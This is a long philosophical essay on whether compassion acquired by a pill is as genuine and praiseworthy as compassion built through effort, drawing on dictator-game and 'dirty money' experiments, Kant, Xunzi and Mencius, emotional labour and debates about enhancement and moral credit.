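People often treat money differently depending on how they got it. Economists study this with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to another player, who has no say. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) begins from an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, in which players shared the money about 40% of the time even though nobody, including the experimenter, could find out what they did.

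Cherry and colleagues combined this anonymity with money that the players had earned. According to *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017), players kept everything 97% of the time when their choices were anonymous, they had earned the money and the stakes were high. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of earning, but *Lecture 58 Ultimatum & Dictator Games* gives separate figures for a similar experiment. There, 17% of players gave nothing when they were given the money, and 80% gave nothing when they had earned it by answering questions from the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools. In a double-blind version with earned money, 96% gave nothing.

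The usual explanation is that people feel entitled to what they have worked for. If generosity is the standard, this somewhat undermines the assumption that people make better use of what they have earned. But it doesn't follow that Alison must be stingy with her hard-won compassion. A player who gives money away has less of it afterwards, whereas comforting a friend doesn't use up a person's compassion and may even increase it.

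Effort also makes people more careful with money. Kingsuwankul and Villeval (2022), in *Do Individuals Take More Risk with Unethically Earned Money?*, let people acquire $1 or $2 by effort, by luck or by lying. Those who could lie played a chief executive whose company had earned 31 cents a share, and they received the larger sum if they announced 35 cents. Everyone then chose how many boxes to collect. Each box added to their winnings, but one hid a bomb that would cost them part of what they already had. People took more risks with money they had won by luck than with money they had worked for, and the liars behaved much like the lucky winners. In a follow-up, liars took fewer risks when the experimenters told them, after they had lied but before they chose boxes, what others considered appropriate behaviour.

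The change in the follow-up suggests that people use money according to how they regard it, which its source influences but does not determine. Someone who really took a compassion pill might similarly regard her compassion as something she got without effort. She might well give it freely to anyone with a sad story, or let it lapse when it became tiring, assuming she could take another pill. Experiments with a dollar or two cannot show how likely this is. Beth would not do this in the thought experiment, because she values her compassion as Alison does.

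A sum of money is separate from the skill of spending it. A fool with a hundred dollars still has a hundred dollars, however badly he spends it. Compassion that counts as a virtue is harder to separate from the skill of using it. Suppose a man feels for everyone he meets, but he lends drinking money to an alcoholic because he can't bear to see him shaking, and he talks all through a widow's first quiet evening. He has plenty of concern but lacks the knowledge that a virtue also requires. So two people have equal compassion in this sense only if their skill and judgement match as well as their concern, which is much more than equal wealth requires.

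### Dirty money

Medical Xpress (2016) describes eight experiments in which Arber Tasimi and Susan Gelman asked more than 1,000 participants how much they wanted money with various histories. The experiments used small and large sums, and both hypothetical and real offers. People were less keen on stolen money, so they don't entirely share economists' traditional assumption that money is fungible, meaning that any dollar can replace any other.

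The two researchers also tested the history of the money separately from the character of the person offering it. According to the Yale Daily News, people most wanted honest money from an innocent person. Next came honest money from a thief, then stolen money from an innocent person, and last stolen money from a thief. They evidently thought the taint belonged to the money. Offering more did not overcome it, although people did prefer a $100 note with snot on it to a $1 note with snot on it. In a later study reported by Medical Xpress (2021), elementary school children also preferred an honest dollar from a bad person to a stolen dollar from someone neutral. Tasimi noted that this varied, and that some people "do treat a dollar like any other".

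Siegel, van der Plas and colleagues (2022), in *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money*, used real payments and real electric shocks. In one study, 28 people in London each made 204 choices between a smaller sum with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more. The shocks were for themselves half the time and for a stranger in the next room the other half. People were less willing to take the extra money when the stranger would get the shocks. But the shocks depended on the participant's choice, so someone who refused the extra money might have cared only about the stranger and not about where the money came from. Tasimi and Gelman's experiments are better evidence about the source itself, because the theft in their scenarios had already happened.

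*Mental Money Laundering* (Imas, Loewenstein and Morewedge, 2021) examines what people do with money they gained dishonestly. Players first earned money in a game in which they could get more by lying to a partner. The money then went through a lottery, with an 83% chance of getting the same sum back, according to *Breaking Bad* (Seidel, 2025). Some players' notes stayed on the desk the whole time, while the experimenters took other players' notes away and returned the same amount in different ones. Players could then give some of the money to charity. Those who had lied gave more than those who had told the truth, but liars gave significantly less if they had received different notes, as if they had earned the money honestly.

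Pooling money had a similar effect. When Imas and colleagues combined money from an honest source with money from a dishonest one, people spent the whole sum as if it had all come from the honest source. The evidence that people deliberately look for chances to launder money in this way was mixed.

Seidel's own experiment in Magdeburg is a reason for caution. Of the 99 people who could lie, about three-quarters did, compared with 61% in the earlier study, but the liars did not give significantly more to a children's hospice than the truth-tellers. Seidel also expected liars to give less when they donated with someone new than with the person they had deceived, but they gave more. Those donating with the person they had deceived may have worried that a large gift would expose the lie. The donations were joint, so the experiment did not exactly repeat the original, but it suggests that guilt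 about the source of money is easy to disrupt.

The swapped notes are especially relevant to the question about Beth. A player who lied to get twenty dollars has still lied after the experimenters replace the notes. Nothing of moral importance has changed, yet the money feels cleaner. *Money Is Essential* describes a related experiment in which people were less likely to recommend returning stolen or lost money once someone had deposited it in an electronic bank account. The rightful owner's claim is surely as good after the deposit as before. In both cases, people's sense that the money was tainted depended partly on whether the same physical notes were still there, which is a poor guide to who had done wrong or who was owed anything.

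Some reluctance to accept dirty money is sensible. *When tainted money should fund public goods* reports that the public and professional fundraisers, when judging donations from criminals, gave heavy weight to whether the money came from the crime. A charity that keeps the proceeds of a fraud may be keeping what belongs to the victims. But this reason doesn't apply to Beth, because her compassion doesn't belong to anyone else.

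These experiments show that many people care about the source of money, so a defender of Beth cannot claim that everybody treats sources as irrelevant. But they don't show that people are right to care. Someone who feels uneasy about compassion from a pill might be responding to a real defect, or might be doing what the liars did and treating a physical fact about the compassion's history as a moral stain. We can't tell which from the unease alone, so we need to ask what exactly is wrong with Beth's compassion.

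### A book, a cup of espresso and a castle

Other writers have used comparisons that avoid some of money's peculiarities. Colgrove and colleagues use a book, which an author could write over years or produce by pressing a button. This comparison is better in one respect, because a good book is worth having for its own sake and not only for what it can be exchanged for. They also describe an author who works on a book for years and dies before finishing it, and they think there was still something valuable in the writing. Similarly, if Alison had died in her third year of trying to be kinder, her efforts would still have been worth something, whereas there would have been nothing comparable to admire if Beth had died on the way to the pharmacy.

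However, a book is separate from its author, while Beth's pill changes Beth herself. Someone who pressed the button would own a brilliant book but might be unable to explain parts of it. A closer comparison would be a button that made a person able to write the book, understand all of it and answer her critics. Most readers would find that button much harder to imagine, and they would probably be less sure that it had only saved her time.

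Zagzebski's espresso example comes from a debate, going back to Plato, about why knowing something is better than merely having a true belief about it. One popular theory is that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, such as good eyesight. Zagzebski objected that a reliable source doesn't make its product any better. A good cup of espresso tastes just as good if it came from a machine that usually makes bad espresso.

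This seems to be what a defender of Beth needs. Suppose the pill works on one person in fifty and does nothing for the rest. That would be a reason to test Beth's compassion before relying on it, but if it passed every test, the pill's failure in other people would not make her compassion any worse.

Zagzebski thought that knowledge is better than true belief, so she drew a different conclusion from the example. She concluded that a person's belief is more like an act than like a cup of coffee made by a machine, because an act can be better for the motive it expresses. A visit to a sick friend, for instance, is better if it comes from concern than if it comes from hope of an inheritance, because the motive is part of what the visitor is doing. But Beth's visits do come from concern, so they have whatever value a good motive adds.

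Compassion is more like the espresso machine than the coffee, because it is a lasting trait that produces kind acts for years, while a cup of espresso is finished in a minute. People who buy an espresso machine care very much whether it is reliable and hardly at all about the age of the factory that built it. They might ask about the factory before the machine had made any coffee, but they would have no reason to after ten years of good coffee.

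The castle comparison is the only one of these that favours the critics. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) ask whether a robot could have authentic empathy. They take up an argument Lim made with Hiroshi Okuno in 2015 that an authentic copy must reproduce how the original was made as well as its essential features. A theme-park castle may have all the right towers and parapets, but it would be more convincing if skilled artisans had built it with eighteenth-century techniques. Similarly, they suggest, a robot's empathy might seem more authentic if it developed as a child's does. Lim and Okuno built a simple robot of this kind, which learned from human caregivers who praised, comforted and scolded it.

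Authenticity in buildings depends largely on history, so the method of construction matters. But the comparison requires the method to determine whether a castle is authentic, and the method alone can't do that. A castle that artisans finished last spring is still a modern replica, however they cut the stone. And if the point of a castle is to keep an army out, a concrete one that does so is a real castle, even if its wall is ugly. Lim and Yalçin also say only that the process may affect the *perception* of authentic empathy, which is a weaker claim than that it makes empathy authentic.

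They have a better reason for wanting robots to learn from experience, which is that it is hard to see how anyone could understand a feeling they had never had. A robot that has never been in distress may not know what distress is like. Beth has been unhappy, frightened and lonely, and the pill does not erase those experiences.

Lim and Yalçin also mention that robots, unlike people, can build directly on what other robots have learned. Suppose a robot spends five years with human caregivers, and an engineer copies everything it has learned into a second robot of the same design, which has had no upbringing. If the first robot had real empathy, it is hard to see what the second would be missing, unless a history of one's own is valuable in itself. Lim and Yalçin leave room for the second robot to have real empathy when they suggest that the necessary experience might be "collectively shared"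 instead of a robot's own. A machine that copied a nurse's knowledge would likewise be drawing on someone else's experience.

### Where the likeness ends

A cashier can check in a few seconds that two sums are equal. We can't check in this way that two people are equally compassionate, because much of what makes them so will appear only in situations that haven't happened yet. Beth's friend may therefore want to know about her past as evidence. A shopkeeper seldom needs such evidence about money, but will hold a note up to the light if it looks doubtful.

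Unlike concern, money also depends on other people's acceptance. If everyone refused dollars tomorrow, the cleaner's hundred would be as useless as the forger's. If nobody believed that Beth was concerned about her friend, she might be less able to help him, but she would still be concerned. This difference is in her favour, because other people's suspicions about the pill cannot make her concern unreal.

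Any hundred dollars will repay a hundred-dollar debt, but people are less flexible about who cares for them. If a man's sister stops visiting him, an equally kind stranger who comes instead does not replace her. That alone is no objection to engineered concern, because it is about whose concern he has, not how that person acquired it. But he may also want his sister to care about him in particular, because of the childhood they shared and what he has been to her since. If a pill made her kinder to everybody, including him, he might reasonably feel that this was not quite what he had missed. He would have much less to complain about if the pill removed an old resentment and let her remember why she was fond of him. In both cases, he wants to know what she cares about now and why.

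Moral skills resemble money more than moral motivations do. The ability to notice that a patient is frightened is a means to an end, as money is, although one person can't transfer it to another. If two nurses read faces equally well in every situation, it would be odd to call one nurse's ability counterfeit.

Concern is not a means in the way money is, because it determines how a person uses her money and skills. Judging concern by its results leaves out the difference between Beth and the hired visitor who brings soup and feels nothing. The comparison with money therefore gives very little reason to accept that Beth's concern is genuine. Her concern may still be genuine, but showing that requires the argument that Beth and Alison are duplicates. That argument depends on what the two women feel and why, so it doesn't need the comparison with money.

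## Whether pretence and simulation can lead to real concern

A call-centre worker who reads condolences off a script and feels nothing is faking concern. A reader who weeps over *Anna Karenina* is weeping for a fictional woman. Many people hope that both can come to care about real people, the worker by saying kind things until he means them and the reader by extending her sympathy to her neighbours. If the origin of concern does not matter, concern that began in either way would be as genuine as any other, but it is less clear that concern can begin in these ways.

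### Kant's small change

Immanuel Kant thought that pretended goodwill could become real. In a passage on "permissible moral illusion" in his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he writes that the more civilised people are, the more they are actors. They make a show of affection, respect, modesty and unselfishness, which he says deceives nobody because everyone understands that it is not sincere. But people who play these parts for long enough gradually develop the virtues they had only pretended to have, and these become part of their character.

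Kant then compares virtue in social life to *Scheidemünze*, or small change. Only a child would take these coins for real gold, but having them in circulation is better than having nothing, and people can eventually exchange them for gold, though "with considerable loss". Kant does not explain the loss, but presumably it is that most people show far more goodwill than they ever come to feel.

Gregory (2022), in *Kant's Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved*, finds two explanations in Kant of how pretended virtue might become real. The first is self-mastery, as when a guest who would like to insult his host stays polite to keep the peace and discovers that he can control himself. The second is attraction. People love and respect those who seem kind, so they come to love the appearance of kindness and adopt it themselves, which in time makes it easier to love kindness itself.

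Self-mastery explains restraint much better than it explains concern, since two neighbours who loathe each other can stay civil for forty years. Attraction is more promising, but someone can easily love being thought kind without loving kindness. Kant adds a helpful qualification in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he writes that good manners promote a feeling for virtue "by a striving to bring this illusion as near as possible to the truth" (Gregory's translation). If the improvement comes from this striving, manners improve people who want to be what they appear to be, but they won't reform a well-mannered swindler.

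Kant also says we should value a show of goodness in others, because something serious may come of it. But he wants people to wipe it away without mercy in themselves, because self-love uses it to hide their faults. For example, a man may repent on his deathbed and take this for real improvement. So someone who pretends to be good has to remember that he is pretending.

According to Louden (2021), in *'An Illusion of Affability that Inspires Love'*, the eighteenth-century thinkers Rousseau and Montesquieu were deeply critical of politeness, while Kant saw more good in it than harm. The contemporary French philosopher André Comte-Sponville sides with Kant in *A Small Treatise on the Great Virtues*, arguing that good manners come before good deeds and prepare the way for them. Parents teach a two-year-old to say "thank you" long before she can be grateful, and most children become capable of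 gratitude. But those children also grow up among people who love them, so it is hard to tell how much the manners contributed.

### Xunzi and Mencius

Chinese philosophers had disagreed about something similar two thousand years earlier. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, held that human nature is bad and that "what is good is artifice", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* translates it. He used "nature" to mean whatever people have from birth, including a fondness for profit that leads to quarrels and robbery if they just follow it. "Artifice" translates *wei*, his word for the traits and habits that people acquire through their own conscious actions. Philosophy Break's *Mengzi Xunzi on Human Nature* quotes a translation that uses "deliberate efforts" instead. The character for *wei* can also mean "false", and it appears in a modern Chinese word for a counterfeit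 banknote.

Xunzi thought that goodness acquired through *wei* is real. In a passage quoted in Buckingham's *Xunzi on Crafting Ourselves*, Xunzi compares people to crooked wood, which needs a press frame to become straight. Wood straightened this way really is straight. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the wood is passive, whereas *wei* is a person's own activity.

Xunzi's method was ritual, learned from a teacher. At a village drinking ceremony, for example, the host fetches the guest of honour in person, and the guests toast one another in order of age. By taking part, they gradually grasp the moral principles behind the form, so a boy who raises his cup at the right moment without knowing why has made a start. But many of Xunzi's rituals involve no pretence. He describes the three-year mourning period for a parent as a form that people established "with reference to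 emotions", so it helps mourners express a grief they already have.

Mencius, who lived in the century before Xunzi, thought that people are born with the beginnings of goodness. He asks us to imagine someone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well. In the translation used by 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi’s Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018), anyone would feel "alarm and compassion", and not because they wanted to win over the child's parents or gain fame among the neighbours, or because they disliked the child's cries. The first two motives can lead people to pretend, and the third would be closer to personal distress than to concern.

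Another English version, *Mencius, 4th Century BC, The Small Child and the Well*, uses the phrase "fright and dismay", which could describe only distress, although it speaks of commiseration a few sentences later. Mencius rules out annoyance at the cries, so he must have meant more than distress. He calls such feelings sprouts, and does not say that everyone would save the child. He thinks that people who fail to develop these feelings cannot even look after their own parents.

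Xunzi replied that Mencius had confused people's nature with their deliberate efforts. They disagreed less than it sounds, because they used the word "nature" differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, both thought that everyone can become good and that doing so takes great effort.

Mencius and Xunzi would still expect different things of the call-centre worker. If Mencius is right, the worker already has some compassion, and talking to bereaved people all day gives it a chance to grow. If Xunzi is right, the worker has to build concern out of desires that are not yet concern, which takes a good teacher and well-designed rituals. A script written to shorten calls might do nothing for him. The example of the child at the well seems to favour Mencius, since it is hard to imagine seeing the child about to fall and feeling nothing. But every adult who imagines the scene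 has had an upbringing, so the feeling could come from training thorough enough to seem inborn.

### Surface acting and deep acting

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described flight attendants whose employers required them to be warm to passengers, and called this kind of work emotional labour. She distinguished surface acting, which is showing a feeling one doesn't have, from deep acting, which is trying to feel it. An attendant with a rude, drunken passenger can put on a smile, but she can also tell herself that he is probably frightened of flying and think of him as a child until she is less angry.

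Eric Larson and Xin Yao applied the distinction to doctors in *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship* (2005). They urged doctors to practise both kinds of acting consciously, and argued that doctors who engage in empathy are better healers and find their work more satisfying. According to the University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005), Larson thought all health professionals should show empathy even when it is hard.

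According to the university's account, deep acting uses imagination and emotional memories to produce "genuine feelings of empathy". Whether it produces empathy probably depends on which one the doctor uses. Suppose she is about to tell a man that his cancer has returned. If she imagines what he will have to say to his daughters tonight, any sadness she feels is about him. If she instead remembers her grandmother's funeral, she may be just as sad and look just as sympathetic, but her sadness is about her grandmother. It becomes empathy only if the memory helps her to understand him.

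Medical schools now teach much of the outward behaviour of empathy. Vinson and Underman (2025), in *Clinical Empathy as Emotional Labor in Medical Work*, describe how students learn to greet patients, sit beside them, make eye contact, listen without interrupting and touch a shoulder in a comforting way. They argue that consumerism and corporate medicine have encouraged this move away from an older ideal of detached concern. A hospital that wants satisfied customers has a reason to teach the behaviour whether or not it leads to real concern.

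Some of this behaviour may encourage concern anyway. A doctor who sits down and doesn't interrupt will hear things that a doctor standing at the door will miss. The touch on the shoulder is less likely to encourage concern, because she can do it perfectly while thinking about something else.

### From an act to a motive

Suppose the call-centre worker, Marek, handles claims for a life insurance company. His supervisor listens to recordings and gives him a bonus for sounding sympathetic. At first he reads out the same sentence to everyone. Soon a woman whose husband drank himself to death reacts badly to it, so he begins to listen for how the person died. He still wants the bonus, but to earn it he now has to pay attention to the callers.

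Because he pays attention, he learns things that could move him. One widow tells him that she has been sleeping in a chair because she can't face the bed. If Marek has anything like Mencius's sprout, he may feel a pang. Her voice changes after he replies, and he notices that he has helped. He starts to prefer calls that go this way. He may then start doing things the supervisor never scores, such as ringing back to check that a payment has arrived. Eventually he might do them because he wants the widow to be all right.

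Aristotle's learners also acquire a trait by acting as if they already had it, but they have teachers who care whether they enjoy the right things, while Marek has a supervisor with a scoring sheet. No step in his story guarantees the next. The least certain step is from liking the calls that go well to wanting the callers to be well, because Marek might be enjoying their gratitude. He would then still be acting for a reward, with gratitude in place of the bonus.

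Practice can also improve Marek's act without making him any kinder. After a year he may be able to classify a caller within ten seconds and produce the right tone while reading the football scores. His moral skill has grown, but he no longer needs to give callers the attention that might have led to concern. With surface acting, progress towards concern is especially likely to stall, because a performer who can produce a convincing display without feeling has less and less reason to work at the feeling.

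A call handler who has to show concern all day may wear himself out. Hochschild thought that workers who identified wholeheartedly with the job risked burnout. Those who kept themselves apart from it were less at risk, but might despise themselves as insincere or become cynical about acting altogether. A worker taking his fortieth call of the week from a bereaved person may protect himself by no longer taking in what callers tell him. Pressing him to show more concern could then make him care even less, and he might do better with fewer calls and a colleague to talk to.

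Kant's warning covers a less obvious way to fail. Marek's scores are excellent and his callers tell him he is wonderful, so he concludes that he must be a compassionate man. Once he believes that, he has no reason to keep trying to be one.

### Feeling for people who do not exist

Marek at first lacks feeling for callers who are real, whereas readers of novels feel pity for people who don't exist. In *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975), the philosopher Colin Radford pointed out that three things we are inclined to believe cannot all be true: readers pity Anna, they know that she never existed, and people can pity someone only if they believe that the person exists and is suffering. To support the last claim, Radford imagined a man in a bar who tells a harrowing story about his sister and then says he has no sister. His listener stops pitying her at once. Radford concluded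 that our pity for Anna, however natural, is incoherent.

Kendall Walton avoided the contradiction by denying that readers literally pity Anna. His main example in *Fearing Fictions* (1978) is Charles, who watches a horror film in which green slime oozes towards the camera. Charles's heart pounds and he grips his chair, but he doesn't run out of the cinema or warn his friends. Walton says that Charles has quasi-fear, the sensations of fear without the belief that he is in danger, and that he is playing a game of make-believe in which the slime threatens him. Tears for Anna would similarly involve quasi-pity. Walton later stressed that novels and films do genuinely move people. He denied only that they literally feel pity for a character.

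Other philosophers instead reject the claim that real emotion requires belief, and think a vivid thought is enough to cause it. A woman on a safe balcony can shudder at the thought of falling, though she doesn't believe she will fall.

Kant's distinction between deception and illusion helps with the man in the bar. Gregory explains that Kant calls an appearance a deception if it vanishes once people know the truth, as when they take a painted statue for a living person, and an illusion if it persists even though they know it is unreal. The story about the sister was a deception. If the man had read it aloud as a short story, his listener might have been moved and stayed moved. So the example shows that pity can depend on a belief, but not that it always does. It is still puzzling that knowing the truth ends pity for the sister but not for Anna.

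Whether a response to Anna is real empathy depends on which part of empathy we mean. A reader who works out why Anna is jealous uses the same cognitive empathy that she would use on a jealous friend. She can also be wrong about the reason, because the novel contains evidence for it. Her sadness also looks like the affective empathy she would feel for the friend, since it is a response to what Anna goes through and not to the reader's own life. Walton is much more persuasive about concern. Caring about someone's welfare for her own sake includes being ready to help her, and nobody can help Anna. Most readers who cry at Anna's death would also be annoyed by an edition in which she survived.

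People could practise responding to suffering even when the sufferer isn't real, much as pilots practise flying in a simulator. The pilot practises a real skill as long as the controls respond as an aeroplane's would. Medical schools use actors as patients in much the same way. A student who tries to comfort an actor playing a widow may discover that she talks too much when she is nervous. The actor can tell her so afterwards, which a real widow probably wouldn't.

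Concern is harder to practise like this, because caring about an imaginary person requires so little sacrifice. The student can go home when the session ends, and nobody will be worse off if she does the exercise badly. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), described a Russian lady who weeps over the characters in a play while her coachman freezes to death outside. James thought that people who often enjoy such feelings without acting on them get into the habit of not acting. He recommended doing something for someone after every moving concert, even if it was only giving up a seat on a tram. Gregory describes Kant as believing in an indirect duty to cultivate sympathetic feelings. Kant told people to seek out the poor and not to avoid sickrooms, where they would meet real people who needed help.

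The response of James's lady is neither concern nor practice for it. Another member of the audience might go home and, because of the play, notice how cold her own coachman looks. Her feeling began with a fictional character but is now directed at a real person, and she gives him a blanket. Rehearsing concern in imagination can therefore be useful if it changes what a person notices and does afterwards. We need experiments to find out how often this happens.

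*Clouds Over Sidra* doesn't raise Radford's puzzle, since Sidra exists and the viewer knows it, but a simulation of an invented refugee would. Its viewer might still come to care about real refugees, although Ramirez and colleagues would worry that she had a false idea of what they need.

### When the pretence is over

People pretend to care when they show signs of concern for some reason other than concern. So Marek stops pretending once his callers' welfare would be enough to make him treat them as he does. He can still want the bonus, just as a devoted nurse can want her salary.

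He also doesn't need to feel something on every call. A nurse at the end of a night shift may feel only tiredness and still put on a warm smile because she knows a frightened patient needs one. This is surface acting. She is faking the warmth, but her concern is real because she does it for the patient's sake.

There may be no single moment when Marek's concern becomes real. After a call that shakes him, he could decide to try to mean what he says. From then on he is no longer simply faking, though he may have a long way to go. According to Damstra (2023), in *The Change of Heart, Moral Character and Moral Reform*, Kant similarly thought that moral reform requires both a "change of heart" and a gradual reformation. If so, the slow awakening of virtue through good manners is not enough for moral reform.

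An obvious test is to take away the rewards by having the company stop scoring calls. If Marek turns curt within a week, he was pretending. If he stays kind, the result is less clear, because a habit can outlast the reason for it. Mencius's test of surprise has a similar weakness. It relies on the onlooker at the well having no time to think of the neighbours' praise, but after three years Marek can say "I'm so sorry for your loss" out of habit, without thinking.

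It is easier to tell whether Marek cares when callers need something other than a performance of sympathy. One caller finds condolences hard to bear and wants the form finished before her children get home. If Marek cares about her, he will drop the sympathy and fill in the form. Another caller would be better off with a colleague who speaks her language. Marek will gladly pass her on if he wants her to get help, but he will find reasons to keep her on the line if he wants to be the one she thanks.

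Even a long run of such cases could not prove that his motives are what they seem. Kant held that we can never know whether an action is morally good. *Kant on Moral Illusion and Appraisal of Others* (2017) argues that his ethics nevertheless requires us, out of concern for other people's moral well-being, to represent their actions as good while knowing we may be mistaken. Marek's callers can reasonably give him this benefit of the doubt. He should be slower to give it to himself, and he might begin by examining his motives with callers who are rude to him, since he gets no thanks for helping them.

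## Whether engineered empathy deserves less credit

Suppose Marek's concern has become real after three years of acting, while his colleague Ines has cared about callers since her first shift. Some people would praise Marek more because he had further to go, and others would praise him less because a bonus got him started. Neither opinion implies that he doesn't care. Similarly, Beth could deserve much less praise than Alison even if her compassion is just as good.

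Beth might deserve praise both for becoming compassionate and for what she does out of compassion, such as sitting up all night with her grieving friend. The pill plainly affects how much credit she deserves for becoming compassionate. It is less obvious why the pill should affect her credit for sitting up with her friend, since she loses as much sleep as Alison would.

### The cheapened achievement argument

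Critics of drugs in sport and in examinations often say that drugs make success cheap. Gordon and colleagues turn this complaint into an argument about moral improvement, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person reaches a moral aim by using an enhancer, the enhancer undermines her reaching it through substantial effort and ability of her own.
2. The value or praiseworthiness of a moral achievement depends on such effort and ability.
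3. So using an enhancer undermines the value or praiseworthiness of the achievement.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the word "undermines" makes it vague. The achievement could lose all its worth or only some of it. Gordon and colleagues keep the ambiguity because they find it in the critics' own versions of the argument. A reader might also accept the argument for praise but not for value.

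Critics also defend the first premise. Kass objects that enhancers disconnect what people do from the effort they put in. Harris and the philosopher Nicholas Agar think that people value an achievement partly because the achiever might have failed, so an enhancer that guarantees success makes it less impressive. Beth ran no risk of failing to become kind, but she can still fail her friend on a bad day, as Alison can, so this objection hardly applies to what she does afterwards.

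Gordon and colleagues accept the first premise for a pill like Beth's but reject it for facilitative means, which help only if the person does much of the work herself. Someone who ignores every question from a Socratic AI assistant will not improve, just as a student who sleeps through a seminar will not. If she does improve, she can take credit for thinking the questions through.

This reply is partly convincing, but help can make the remaining work very easy. Gordon and colleagues consider someone who takes a facilitative drug and then sees things differently with hardly any effort. They answer that a quick decision can still be praiseworthy because of what the person gives up. Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's dilemma, in which a man must choose between joining the French Resistance and staying at home to look after his mother. He might decide in a moment, but he would lose something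 important either way.

### Reaching the summit by helicopter

Gordon and colleagues support the second premise by citing Bradford (2012), who argues in *The Value of Achievements* that a good product, such as a cure for cancer, cannot account for an achievement's overall value, and that difficulty is valuable too. A climber who struggles to the top of Everest has achieved something, while a passenger who gets there by helicopter has not.

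In *Featured Philosop-her*, a blog post about her later book, Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most adults. The competence requirement excludes people who struggle towards a goal without really understanding what they are doing. It still allows for luck, which helped in the development of penicillin.

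Bradford explains how difficulty could be good, even though people usually try to avoid it, by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that a good human life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities well. She counts the will among these capacities, and difficult tasks exercise it extensively. She points to hobbies as evidence that people value difficulty for its own sake. People bake their own bread, for example, when they could easily buy better.

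If Bradford is right, Alison has achieved something in becoming compassionate and Beth has not. But Bradford's theory places the extra value in the process of acquiring compassion, so it gives no reason to think that Beth's compassion is worse. The climber and the helicopter passenger reach the same summit. Exercising one's will can also be valuable without deserving moral praise. A recluse who masters very hard chess problems may have a better life for it without having earned anyone's moral admiration.

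The comparison with mountaineering also makes difficulty look more important than it is in morality. Being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, as Bradford says, so most of the value is in the climb. If someone is injured near the summit, rescuers should take a helicopter. Compassion is more like a rescue, because other people need it. Bradford herself says that obligations to others often give people stronger reasons than the value of achievement does.

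Some philosophers think Bradford relies too heavily on difficulty. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a violin virtuoso who easily plays a piece that is technically almost impossible. His achievement is hard to explain by how difficult it was for him. Hirji (2019), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, objects that Bradford considers only one human capacity, the will, when an achievement might fully exercise or express others. On a view like this, Beth could achieve something after taking the pill, for instance by using all her insight to work out why her friend has stopped answering the phone.

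### Sandel's pharmacist

Defenders of the cheapened achievement argument often quote the political philosopher Michael Sandel on baseball. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) compares a player who hits seventy home runs through training with one who hits them with the help of steroids. He writes that as the drugs contribute more, our admiration shifts "from the player to his pharmacist". By the same reasoning, Beth's friend should thank whoever made Beth's pill.

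Beth's friend might well thank the chemist who invented the pill for making her kinder. If the invention took twenty years of work, it was a great achievement by Bradford's definition. But Beth was the one who stayed with her friend when he broke down and gave up a night's sleep for him. He can be grateful to both Beth and the chemist without crediting the chemist with what Beth did, just as a patient can be grateful to his surgeon's teachers without crediting them with the operation.

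Sandel gives little support to the view that effort is what counts. He worries less about enhancement reducing effort than about "hyperagency", his term for a drive to remake human nature to suit our own purposes, which leaves people unable to appreciate talents as gifts. He observes that people admire both Pete Rose, a baseball player who succeeded through grit, and Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look effortless. He adds that nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player deserves more acclaim than Michael Jordan for training harder.

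Sandel's deeper objection would therefore be that Beth tried to master her own character, not that she avoided work. But Alison tried to master hers too, and for much longer. Sandel allows people to cultivate their gifts, so he could say that Alison developed what she already had while Beth replaced it. Even then, it would be odd to ask a woman who frightens her children to appreciate her temper as a gift. Sandel also hopes that a sense of giftedness will make people humble about their talents. Beth has at least as much reason for humility as Alison, since she can hardly credit her kindness to her own hard work.

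### No pain, no praise

Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, reject what they call "no pain, no praise", the assumption that people earn praise by suffering for it. They describe two men, Jacek and Maurice, who both dislike exercise and run a marathon in 2 hours and 58 minutes. Jacek forces himself to train. Maurice takes a drug that makes training less of a burden, so he trains more often and for longer.

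Maslen and colleagues concentrate on drugs that affect motivation because these seem to threaten credit the most. A drug that improves a capacity usually leaves the person plenty to do. If it made a nurse better at noticing distress, she would still have to sit down with the patient and listen. But if it made her want to sit with him, it would seem to do the hard part for her. Some stimulants that students take to become cleverer may work by increasing motivation. Maslen and colleagues quote an Adderall user who said the main benefit was "I don't mind doing work". Beth's pill is a much more ambitious motivational drug.

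They argue that praise depends on *costly commitment* to a worthwhile end. A person shows such commitment when she voluntarily keeps giving the end priority and spends limited resources on it, such as time, money, energy and the chance to do something else. Effort is only one of these costs. Their rough formula adds the cost of the commitment to its strength, then multiplies the sum by the value of the end. A man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass earns almost no praise, because that end has almost no value. A strong commitment to a cruel end makes a person more blameworthy. They also adjust the value of the end to a person's abilities, so that people with few talents can still earn the highest praise.

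By this measure, Maurice deserves less praise than Jacek if they differ only in that Maurice made less effort. But he may deserve as much if he trained longer or risked side effects. Taking the drug can also show how serious he is. Maslen and colleagues compare it to making a training timetable or putting temptations out of reach, which people usually admire even though these steps are meant to make things easier. An athlete whose coach slips the drug into her breakfast deserves no such credit, because she didn't choose to take it.

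The same distinction separates Beth from Daniel, who woke up with an implant he never asked for. Daniel deserves no praise for becoming compassionate, though he may deserve some for deciding to keep his new concern and for missing his train to help a neighbour. Beth's choice to take the pill shows little commitment if she couldn't be bothered to work on herself, but a good deal more if she wanted to stop hurting her family, even though swallowing a pill takes a second. Gordon and colleagues similarly allow that someone who picks a sure cure for her temper may deserve praise for that decision, compared with doing nothing or repeatedly trying and failing.

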